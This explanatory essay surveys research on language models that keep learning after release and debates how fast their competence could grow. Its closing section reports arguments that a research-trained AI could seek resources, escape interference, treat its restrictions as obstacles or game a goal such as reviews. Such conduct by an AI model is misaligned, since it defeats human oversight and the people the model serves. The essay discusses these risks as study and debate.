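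The original model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without seeing the passages. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding the model's first attempts at implications raised it to 39.7%. After the two rounds, the model reached 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it got by training on implications from the much stronger GPT-4.1.

A better instruction raised the score even more than those two rounds. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the original model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4%. Two rounds of practice with that instruction then raised the score to 55.6%. So the model did learn to write better training material, but much of the total gain could be had by changing one sentence in the instruction.

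In a second experiment, a small model chose the settings for its own training on puzzles from ARC, an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3 that uses coloured grids. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them after suitable training. With practice at choosing settings, the model succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), five at each puzzle, compared with 20% without practice. Settings designed by people succeeded on all eight puzzles.

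SEAL also gradually forgot earlier passages as the researchers gave it new ones, although its accuracy on them did not collapse. The researchers had not added any of the remedies for forgetting, so better results may be possible. Computing time is another obstacle. Testing a self-edit means training and questioning a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of practice involved 750 such tests and took about six hours on two high-end chips.

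SEAL also needs someone to supply questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. This would let SEAL learn from ordinary text, but it would bring back the problem of a system grading its own work.

The model in SEAL therefore partly controls how it learns, but not what it learns. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects data or improves the scaffold. In SEAL, it can only be training data and settings for an update method that people chose in advance.

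### Turning a document into weights

Six hours of practice is far too slow for an agent that learns something new every few minutes. Even without that practice, *context distillation*, the standard way of moving a document from context into weights, takes a while. One copy of a model answers questions with the document in its context window, and another copy trains to give the same answers without it. Each new document requires new questions and another round of training.

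Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to predict the result of this process. It reads the activations that the document produces in the original model and outputs a ready-made adapter:

$$\theta_c = \theta + H(c)$$

$\theta$ stands for the original weights, $c$ for the document and $H(c)$ for the adapter. Training the second network requires a large collection of documents, but once trained, it can produce an adapter for a new document in less than a second.

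On short passages from the same source SEAL used, a small Gemma model with such an adapter got 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context window. On longer documents, it got 85.7%, and the update took about a fifth of a second. Ordinary distillation with 25 practice questions per document took nearly eight minutes and got 74.5%. Charakorn and colleagues accept that ordinary distillation would probably score higher with hundreds or thousands of questions, but with that many, each update would take far too long for a conversation.

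The method can also store information from texts too long for the model's context window. In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long text and asked the adapted model to recall it. The model was almost always right for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although its context window held only 8,000. The second network had been trained on texts of no more than 256 tokens.

Updates that need this little computation could happen constantly, which removes one practical obstacle to continual learning. But Doc-to-LoRA's adapter is meant to reproduce what the model would say with the document in front of it. If the model can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook when it reads one, an adapter that copies its answers won't help it understand. So Doc-to-LoRA makes what the model learns in context last longer, but doesn't help it understand much more than it could by reading. SEAL's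 experiments with passages don't go beyond this either, because Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could already understand when it read them.

### A model that sets its own exercises

A model can learn more than it understands on first reading if it practises and something outside it checks the results. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent its own programming exercises and used a Python interpreter to check them. The model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out one of the three from the others. It might predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

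Training rewards the model for correct solutions and also for proposing useful exercises. If it solves a share $s$ of its attempts at an exercise, the reward for proposing that exercise is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

For example, an exercise earns a reward of 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, 0.125 if the model solves it in seven, and zero if the model always or never solves it. As the model improves, its old exercises earn less, so it has to find harder ones. Self-play similarly keeps AlphaZero's opponents at the right level.

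The models practised only on code, but they also got better at mathematics. Scores on mathematics tests rose by an average of 10.9 points for one model with 7 billion weights and by 15.2 for a version that specialised in code. Earlier code models trained on exercises from people had gained only 0.65 points on average. Among the code versions, the overall improvement increased with size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

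The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, and Zhao and colleagues chose the kinds of exercise. This is still a good example of self-directed learning, because the model generated its own exercises within those limits and practising on them changed its weights. The researchers did this before any release, but the loop needs no human answers, so a company could keep it running afterwards.

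The models' improvement in mathematics, which they did not practise, also looks like the new general competence that a sharp left turn would require. But they had seen plenty of mathematics in earlier training, so practising programming may just have taught them to use it more carefully.

### Training on a single hard problem

Reinforcement learning can also concentrate on one problem until the system solves it. AlphaEvolve searches for better solutions with a frozen model. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) compare such a model to a student who never takes in the ideas behind an assignment. Their system, TTT-Discover, keeps an archive of solutions, as AlphaEvolve does, but also trains the model on its own attempts.

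A run has 50 rounds and costs about $500. In each round, the model makes 512 attempts, mostly by trying to improve earlier solutions that scored well or that the search has not explored much. A program scores the attempts, and training adjusts an adapter before the next round.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery requires only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

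$$J = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the score, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over attempts and $\beta$ controls how strongly training favours the best ones. Suppose a cautious approach always scores 10, while a risky one scores 20 once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise. The cautious approach has the better average, 10 against 2. With $\beta = 1$, however, $J$ is 10 for the cautious approach and about 17.7 for the risky one, so training moves the model towards taking the risk.

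The system used gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to improve the best known upper bound in a number problem that Erdős posed in 1955. The improvement was small, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, but 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement on the previous human record. The system also wrote a program for an operation used in predicting protein structures. On one type of chip, the program took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. The system did not beat the best known result on another mathematical problem, and in a second programming competition its program was not reliably faster than the human winner's.

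Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested what the training contributed by repeating the protein task with parts of the system switched off. Every version made 25,600 attempts. The researchers measured the times on their own machines, so they differ slightly from the competition result.

| Model trains on its attempts | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
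| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Training the weights barely helped unless the system could also build on earlier solutions. The archive alone brought a large improvement, and adding training cut the time by another 42%. These are single runs on one task, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. Still, the results fit Byrnes's claim that accumulation matters, and they suggest that weight changes and an outside store can help much more together than separately. The training objective also mattered. When the system used the archive but trained for the average score, it reached only 1,986 microseconds, barely better than with no training.

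The competition's organisers said the winning program used a similar strategy to the best human entries but carried it out better. They also warned that its use of less precise numbers, which the rules allowed, could cause trouble in real workloads.

TTT-Discover needs a score that can improve in small steps, which a proof checker doesn't provide. AlphaProof works around this by having a language model produce easier versions of the problem, then training on them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues credit this training as an important part of AlphaProof's silver-medal performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But it helps only if the easier versions are closely enough related to the original.

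TTT-Discover trains a model only to solve the problem at hand, so the adapted model may be worse at everything else. Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept this because only the solution matters after a run. An agent that worked this way could solve many hard problems and still start each new one with its original weights. To keep what it learned, it would need a way to combine hundreds of specialised adapters, which would raise the problem of forgetting again.

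*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model that proposes high-level changes, rather than the much larger model that writes the solutions. This saves money, and a small model that has learned which directions are promising might also be useful on later problems. But it too is trained on one fixed problem at a time, so whether what it learns would carry over is an open question.

### New ability or old ability drawn out

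Elicitation could explain many of these gains. Researchers can check by giving the original model many more attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each problem, though, the original model will almost certainly solve A and has an 87% chance of solving B, for an average of about 93%. The trained model averages 50%. Training made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

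*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training had made the models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce, and had stopped them from producing some rarer solutions.

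Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is very hard.

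Other work supports the elicitation view. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention an experiment where reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem improved a model's results on other problems in the same collection. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so the training must mostly have drawn out abilities the model already had. Several researchers from the pass@k study also worked on *Absolute Zero*, which appeared a month later, and its gains in mathematics may also come from existing abilities.

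NVIDIA's ProRL, also from 2025, reached the opposite conclusion. It trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model beat the original across a wide range of values of $k$, including on some tasks that the original never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were generally larger where the original model was weaker.

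Both results could be right. The models had seen a great deal of mathematics before reinforcement learning began, so it could draw out abilities they already had. They had probably seen far fewer examples of some of ProRL's puzzles, and so had more to learn. Yue and colleagues criticise current training methods but do not claim that reinforcement learning can never add new reasoning. They suggest longer training, which ProRL used, as well as better exploration and more interaction with an environment. They also found that a model can gain new ways of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's solutions, but a frontier system has no stronger model to learn from.

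*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training can go beyond the original model if the exercises follow a curriculum. TTT-Discover provides a different kind of evidence. It compared its full system with 25,600 independent attempts by the original model, which resembles a pass@k test with a very large $k$. On the protein task, the original model's best program was more than four times slower than the full system's, but the archive alone accounted for most of that difference, and training helped much only when combined with the archive. On the Erdős problem, the original model beat AlphaEvolve's record just by making 25,600 attempts, which suggests that models can have abilities that go unnoticed until someone runs enough attempts.

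Pass@k can also make elicitation seem less important than it is. Suppose a research task has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so even 1,000 attempts give it only a 0.1% chance. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task in about 36% of attempts. The model may not have learned any new step, but it can now do a task that it couldn't do in practice before. An agent that builds on its own results has to get many steps right in a row, so greater reliability could make it far more capable. But reliability would not help with a step that requires an idea the model never produces, which is the kind of step Byrnes has in mind.

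### What laboratories have released

In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use, as a human brain does. Transformer gave a similar account in early 2026. Both accounts are too old to show whether this is still true in October 2026, but the *Continual Learning Exam*, which tested systems as recent as Claude Code with Opus 5, still describes frozen weights as the norm in current products. Cursor's models are an exception, but they are specialised for programming, and the company decides when and how they change.

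Besides forgetting, laboratories have other good reasons not to update a model's weights after release. If every user's conversations changed one shared model, a group of malicious users could teach it bad behaviour, and one customer's private information might reach another. Giving each customer separate weights would avoid most of these problems. A LoRA adapter is small enough to make this practical, and Google already lets business customers adapt Gemini with LoRA. But what the model learned from one customer would not be available to the others, so thousands of copies could each have to learn the same thing.

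A laboratory could avoid some of these problems by using a continually trained model only for its own research. It would have fewer users, full access to the old training data and engineers who could undo a bad update. It would also have no obvious reason to announce the model as a product, so the lack of a public release is weak evidence about what companies are doing internally.

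## How fast competence could grow

Self-directed learning inside a laboratory could improve a model by a few per cent a year or many times over in a month. Over a few weeks, the pace depends mostly on how much the model learns from each day's work. Over longer periods, it depends more on whether what the model already knows helps it learn new things faster.

### A toy model of growth

A simple formula can illustrate the difference, though it isn't a forecast. Let $K$ be an agent's useful knowledge, and suppose it grows at the rate

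$$\frac{dK}{dt} = cK^p$$

The number $c$ sets the pace at the start, and $p$ determines how the pace changes as knowledge builds up. If $p$ is 1, an agent that knows twice as much learns twice as fast. If $p$ is 0.5, it learns only 1.41 times as fast, and if $p$ is 1.5, it learns 2.83 times as fast. Starting from $K = 1$, the solution for any $p$ other than 1 is

$$K = \left[1 + (1-p)ct\right]^{1/(1-p)}$$

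and for $p = 1$ it is ordinary exponential growth, $K = e^{ct}$. With $c$ at 0.1 a month, all three agents begin by gaining about 10% a month:

| Months | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 18 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 24 | 4.8 | 11.0 | no value (unbounded at month 20) |

Something the formula leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would slow a real system before its knowledge became infinite at month 20. The first row may be more useful than the last. After six months the three agents are still close together, and ordinary measurement error would make them hard to tell apart.

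Doubling times distinguish the three cases sooner. With $p$ at 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 months and the second 11.7. With $p$ at 1, both take 6.9. With $p$ at 1.5, they take 5.9 and 4.1, so growth is accelerating in the strong sense that each doubling is quicker than the last. Even this depends on how competence is measured. In chess ratings, every 400 points means ten times better odds of winning, so if a player's odds grow exponentially, their rating rises in a straight line.

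$c$ would depend on how long each experiment takes, how many copies of the agent are working, how much the agent learns from each experience and how much of that it retains. Bad judgement also lowers $c$. If judgement falls below the error threshold, $c$ becomes negative, and the agent knows less the longer it works.

Two opposing forces set $p$. Knowledge helps an agent learn more by letting it build better tools and choose better experiments. But the easy discoveries come first, so later ones are harder. If doubling its knowledge makes an agent twice as productive but makes the next discovery 1.41 times as hard, it learns 1.41 times as fast, and $p$ is 0.5. For proportional growth to accelerate, the agent's learning speed has to more than double each time its knowledge doubles, even after allowing for the harder problems. $p$ need not stay constant. It might be high while an agent is new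 to a field and fall as the easy results run out.

### Whether the start would be abrupt

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope allows that AI systems could improve quickly by doing AI research or by continuing to refine their own training data. He expects the gains from both to be less abrupt and less general than the human leap. An AI that writes itself better chemistry exercises should get better at chemistry, but he thinks it will have trouble with a new subject until it gathers data on it.

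The second route was already in use when he wrote in 2023, and he lists several projects in which language models trained on text they had written or revised themselves. Models have improved enormously since then, and much of their training data now comes from other models, but the progress has looked steady rather than sudden.

Commenting on the essay, Byrnes proposed another route, in which somebody gets autonomous learning to work stably in a language model or a similarly general system. He doubted that this would be gradual or narrow. AlphaZero was one of the first systems of its kind that anyone got to work at all, and it went from beginner to superhuman within days. A method for stable autonomous learning would presumably apply to many subjects at once. (His later bet, on a transition slower than a single training run, is more cautious.)

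AlphaZero is a favourable example because it had a perfect verifier and played games at computer speed, which made its $c$ in the toy model huge. An agent learning to run a business would have far fewer completed attempts to learn from.

Another reader of the essay, replying to Byrnes, did not think autonomous learning was a special route. While developers have plenty of good text, they will use whichever method produces the most ability for a given amount of computing, and autonomous learning may well be the worse method. It would become important only if the data ran out. A jump would follow only if developers failed for years to find any workable method while computing power accumulated, and then found one that worked very well before finding one that worked moderately. Companies could then suddenly scale up their training a hundredfold.

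The reader pointed out that one could tell the same story about any invention. A better design than the transformer, for example, would produce the same jump if it suddenly succeeded after a long period of failure. The jump is abrupt because the algorithmic improvement is large, and the reader saw no reason why improvements in autonomous learning should be larger than others. As a rough guess, autonomous learning might need five times as much computing as ordinary training to get the same result, and probably less than a hundred times as much.

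Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which someone has a week to come up with a good AI experiment. She can read randomly chosen AI papers, spending exactly one second on each word, or she can follow whatever seems promising and stop to think when she is confused. She would make far more progress the second way, and ordinary training resembles the first.

The reader agreed about the person, and also about what would happen if an AI could learn like her. Reading ten trillion tokens at one word a second would take about 317,000 years, and a system that learned from all of that text as efficiently as a human would improve explosively. But existing systems are far less efficient than that, and the reader expected them to get closer in many steps, just as they have improved gradually with other techniques.

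The two of them agree about the outcome but disagree about how big the steps will be. Suppose learning during use has to become 100 times more efficient before it matters much. If one invention achieves this, $c$ rises a hundredfold at once. If it takes ten inventions over several years, each makes learning about 1.6 times as efficient and none looks like a turning point. The methods in earlier sections came as a series of partial successes, each with obvious defects, and Cursor's live training is already in commercial use. Both facts favour the reader's expectation of small steps. But a series of small steps can still change behaviour suddenly if one of them takes a system past a threshold, such as the point at which it starts to gain more from its own conclusions than it loses.

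### What more time has bought so far

With any $p$ above zero, an agent learns more on its tenth day than on its first. Measurements have often shown the opposite.

In 2024, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, published RE-Bench, which compares human experts and AI agents on the same seven problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agents.

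The agents tended to do best when they split their time into short runs and kept the best result. This sharply limits the benefit of extra time. Suppose each run lasts half an hour and the scores follow a bell curve. Two hours allows four runs, and the best of four is on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the typical score. Eight hours allows 16 runs and reaches about 1.8, and 32 hours allows 64 and reaches about 2.3. Each fourfold increase in time adds less than the one before, because nothing learned in one run carries over to the next.

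The 32 human hours combined separate eight-hour attempts, so the doubled score does not show anyone learning for 32 hours. The rise between two and eight hours is more informative because it happened within single attempts, though some of it presumably came from people needing the first hour or two just to read the code.

Those agents are now very old, and newer systems can use time much better when they build on their own results. TTT-Discover did far better on its protein task when it built on earlier solutions and trained on them than when it made the same number of independent attempts. But this was one task with a quick automatic score. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score and stopped exploring early, so extra time helped them little.

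Perhaps $p$ differs so much between subjects that a single figure for "AI progress" means very little. A system could accelerate for a while in programming and mathematics but barely improve at choosing research projects. Scores on a single problem also understate $p$, because a program can get only so fast, so its score will level off even if the agent is learning more every day.

### One learner with many copies

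Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that copies of an AI, unlike human workers, could merge what they know. If the copies learned on the job and a company combined their lessons, one model would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. He thinks this model might quickly become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms, and he calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

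His argument starts from the fact that models lose what they learn in a session once it ends. When he wrote essays with one, it made good suggestions only after he had rewritten its first few paragraphs, and it had to start again in the next session.

Patel did not expect this to change quickly. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any office job as easily as a person does. One reason was that even ideas that sound simple can take a long time to get working. About two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, the first well-known model trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. He also expected companies to release a flawed early version first, since they compete to ship anything new, so outsiders should have plenty of warning.

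In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel also expects a feedback loop in which the best model attracts the most users and the most complicated work, learns more from them than its rivals learn from theirs, and extends its lead. In the toy model this raises $p$, because a more capable agent gets more experience to learn from. The effect can't last forever, since a model that already does most of the world's office work has few new users to win.

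The same loop would put a company at a disadvantage if it kept its best model to itself. Patel gives the example of Anthropic, which reportedly used its Mythos model internally from February but did not release it to the public until June. Suppose learning from users improves a model by 10% a month. A released model that starts at 1 reaches 1.46 after four months and overtakes an unreleased model that stays at 1.3. This exaggerates the disadvantage, because a company's own engineers are users too, and they may be the best available users for a model to learn AI research from.

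Each extra copy adds less as the number of copies grows. Suppose a lesson comes up once in 10,000 working days. With 1,000 copies at work, the chance that at least one encounters it on a given day is about 10%. With 10,000 copies the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is almost certain. Increasing the number to a million adds practically nothing for this lesson, though it helps with rarer ones. If there are about as many lessons at each level of rarity, every tenfold increase in copies adds roughly the same number of new lessons, so the millionth copy contributes far less than the thousandth.

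Copies help even less when each lesson depends on the one before. If a subject has ten such lessons and each takes a week, learning it takes ten weeks with one copy or a million. Byrnes made a similar point in his comments on Pope's essay. He thinks no stream of sights and sounds could give a person a deep understanding of chemistry in ten minutes, and that adding clones of her would not help.

Combining the lessons is a technical problem of its own. Patel admits that merging many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one, although he expects developers to solve it. The two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with both weights at 1, shows why it isn't just a matter of adding things up:

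- Two copies both meet the input (1, 1), for which the right answer is 4. Each raises both weights by 1. Averaging their changes gives the right answer, but adding them gives 6.
- One copy meets (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), and the right answer is 3 in both cases. Each raises a different weight by 2. Now adding the changes works, and averaging them gives 2 for both inputs.

Merging what copies of a model have learned requires identifying which lessons overlap. In a model with billions of weights, nobody can do this by inspecting the weight changes. Copies that save their lessons as text avoid the problem because a program can delete duplicate notes, but notes have their own limits.

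A company could also keep the copies separate, with one set of weights for each customer. This is expensive if the updates change all the weights, because a chip works efficiently only when it answers many requests with the same weights at once. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its chips fully, and that someone running a private version alone might get less than a hundredth of the efficiency. Small adapters would avoid much of this cost. Without them, companies have a financial reason to pool customers' experience in a few shared models instead of maintaining millions of personal ones.

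### Skills that need practice in the world

Running more copies of an AI doesn't shorten an experiment that takes three weeks. One reader of Pope's essay gave the example of a human researcher who spends a week choosing an experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI that spends an hour choosing one with a 75% chance. Either experiment then takes three weeks to produce a result. The human averages 0.5 successes in 28 days and the AI averages 0.75 in about 21, so the AI makes progress only twice as fast, even though it does a 40-hour week's thinking in an hour and chooses better.

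The delay matters more when each result determines what to try next. Suppose an agent improves by 10% every time it gets feedback. If feedback arrives every week, the agent gets 104 rounds in two years and improves about 20,000-fold. If feedback arrives every six months, the agent gets four rounds in that time and improves by 46%.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that for most skills the only supply is slow, expensive work in the real world. He does not expect AI systems to become good at everything else inside a data centre, even if they take over all of AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In his view, a sealed-off AI would keep improving its test scores and appear to approach superintelligence, but the improvement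 would not carry over to work outside the data centre.

Reed's main exception is programming, because code is the work itself and the internet contains an enormous amount of it. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice, but no record of every step people took in negotiating with a militia or raising money for a company. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He finds the same gap in the board game Dominion, where language models can write plausible strategy advice but do not play well.

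A common reply is that future systems will need much less data, but Reed says that even a huge gain in efficiency is useless when the relevant data do not exist. He also doubts that the gains so far have been in data efficiency, since better data seem to account for much of the progress credited to better algorithms.

Reed has two objections to the other obvious reply, simulation. The first is that an AI that has never done a job can't tell whether its simulation of the job is realistic. He notes that even in software, which is supposed to be the easy case, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. His second, more speculative objection is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Even customers don't know how they will respond to a new product until they can buy it, so no simulation could include that information in advance.

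He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and within five minutes the other players have made it irrelevant. But the example also supports the opposite view, because a player who arrives with general skill and adapts during the game will beat one with a rigid plan, and an AI with good continual learning would adapt in the same way.

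Reed anticipates the argument that automated researchers could perfect a learning algorithm in the data centre, then release a system that picks up any job within moments. He asks how they would know which algorithm was best without testing the candidates on a varied set of real problems.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes observes that natural selection learns by trial and error alone, which works only on tasks that allow an enormous number of trials. People need far fewer because they understand something about the problem before they try anything. An agent that understands more needs fewer slow experiments, although it still has to wait for the ones it runs. His argument is strong for particular skills and weaker for judgement in general.

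### Whether missing data would stop the acceleration

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, answers a question almost identical to Reed's about learning algorithms. It considers a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research, and software then improves very quickly on roughly the same chips. The main product of that research is a system that learns new jobs from as little experience as a person needs, so a process that begins with AIs designing better AIs leads to self-directed learning.

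The reply depends on distinguishing a trained network from the procedure that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's learning procedure produced expert players of both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. The human ability to learn evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet people now use it to learn string theory. Forethought concludes that a good learning algorithm developed on computer tasks would probably work on real jobs too.

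Researchers could also test this as they went along. They might develop an algorithm on mathematics and programming, then see how quickly it learned an online game, specialist accounting software or a hard-to-use government computer system. If it coped with all of these, they would have some reason to expect it to cope with office work. Evolution involved no such tests. AI research is also a real job, and the automated researchers would be doing it every day.

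This is a good answer to the claim that a data centre contains no real problems, but the examples are all successes, and they had limits. AlphaZero's procedure needs a game with known rules that a computer can play out quickly, so it does not transfer to running a company. The proposed tests also rely on quick feedback, such as the immediate response of accounting software. A learner could pass all of them without ever having waited a year to find out whether it had made the right decision.

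Forethought expects missing data to slow things down. When AI first matches human researchers, it will probably still learn less from each example than they do, but it will make up for this with millions of human-written explanations and programs that use today's techniques. No such material will exist for the new techniques it then invents, so it may fall below the human level until it masters them. A few AI-written papers would not be enough, since models learned about the transformer from a vast number of tutorials, arguments and pieces of code as well as the original paper. This slowdown is called the *paradigm tax*. It resembles Byrnes's worry about linear algebra, except that Forethought expects AI systems to get past it by writing a large and varied set of examples or by improving how they learn.

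Data quality would also slow growth. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work, and they build exercises out of software that people have already written. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought and Reed both observe that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may really be progress in data. Reed infers that the process will stall without contact with the world, while Forethought infers that forecasts have been somewhat too fast.

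The toy model makes their disagreement easier to see. Forethought thinks these handicaps are about equally large at every stage, so they lower $c$ but don't change $p$. With $p$ at 1.5, cutting $c$ by a third moves the point of unbounded growth from month 20 to month 30, but growth still accelerates. The Forethought author would be surprised if the handicaps made the process take more than twice as long.

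That conclusion depends heavily on the handicap staying the same size. Suppose that without it, each generation of AI would take 80% as long to develop as the one before, beginning with 10 months. The generations would take 10, 8, 6.4 months and so on, for a total of 50 months. If the handicap makes every generation take 50% longer, the total is 75 months. But if the handicap grows by 30% at every step, each generation takes 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times as long as the last, and there is no acceleration. The handicap could grow this way if each new technique were further from anything people had written about. It could also shrink, because a system that has learned to master one unfamiliar technique may find the next one easier.

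Computing power could affect $p$ more directly. Some improvements to algorithms help only in larger training runs, and by assumption the supply of chips barely grows in this scenario. Forethought accepts that this might halve the parameter that determines whether progress accelerates, which could prevent the explosion. It classifies this as a shortage of computing rather than of data. It also concedes that a lack of data could seriously delay the automation of AI research if practice on one research task does little to improve performance on others.

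Even after a software explosion, the system would have to learn the details of actual jobs. Forethought is much more optimistic than Reed about how quickly this could happen. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per occupation. For a role that only one person fills, the AI would have to shadow that person, which would take longer.

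Companies may refuse to hand over such recordings, because their knowledge sets them apart from competitors. Forethought expects many to agree eventually, either for a very high price or on condition that the AI trained on their data works only for them. The second arrangement prevents the pooling that Patel describes, so learning would be slower. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in highly competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Patel also expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

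The 300 years of recordings are less useful than they sound for some kinds of work. They consist of 1,000 separate periods of four months, and no recording shows a consequence that took longer than four months to appear. They are ample for learning how to process an insurance claim, but would contain very little about whether a bridge design lasts or a reorganisation worked. Old records could fill part of the gap where companies kept them. The recordings also show only what people did, so an agent that tries something different has to wait for its own results.

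## Whether safety training and pre-release tests still hold

An agent that tries something nobody has recorded will also face choices its developers never prepared it for. Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, protect private information and be honest, and then they test it, but they can cover only the situations they have thought of. If the agent later invents a new chemical process, it will have options that did not exist during its safety training. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* calls the human version of this a "self-generated distribution shift", and the inventions that surprised Ev are examples of it.

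### Whether good behaviour carries over as well as ability

Researchers call an AI system *aligned* if it pursues the aims people want it to have. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says that abilities generalise better than alignment does, and describes this as one of the field's central technical challenges.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, gave a reason in 2022. He wrote that reality "hits back" when a false belief leads to wrong predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects a goal. Suppose an agent runs a shop and believes that customers will pay double for a lamp. When sales stop, it learns that it was wrong. But if its goal is good reviews instead of satisfied customers, it may discover that fake reviews work very well. No result in the shop will correct that goal, and more experience will make the agent better at getting reviews.

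*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that training favours simple solutions, and that this helps clever behaviour carry over to new situations much more than it helps good behaviour. On this view, the main danger isn't that the AI misunderstands what its supervisors want.

Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), and Pope has argued similarly. They think it is easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. Almost anyone can say a cure for malaria would be good, but very few could develop one. Human writing is also full of opinions about what is good and bad, so a language model picks up human values along with everything else. A system that enters a new field may therefore understand what people would want there long before it can do much.

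This is convincing about what an agent would know, but knowing what people want doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a con artist also knows what his victims want. The optimists need training to turn that knowledge into good conduct that lasts while the agent learns from other things. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of supervision. Developers supply the correction that Yudkowsky says is missing if they check and correct an agent as it enters each new field, but nobody supplies it if the agent works alone for a long time. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

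Solving hard problems might lead an agent to re-examine its aims. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a summary of a discussion with Soares about this. Soares expected that training an AI to do important research would, by default, also teach it to seek things useful for almost any goal, such as resources and freedom from interference. He did not expect it to absorb its safety training deeply enough to prevent this. Research involves questioning assumptions and finding ways around obstacles, and an AI could treat its own restrictions as another obstacle. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely than Soares did, at least with some training methods.

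### How an agent's goals could change

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues worry that developers would lose control over how an agent that keeps learning generalises from its lessons. Before release, a company can remove training exercises that reward bad behaviour, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever work it gets. This is in effect another phase of training, aimed at doing the job well. Work changes people in the same way. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation.

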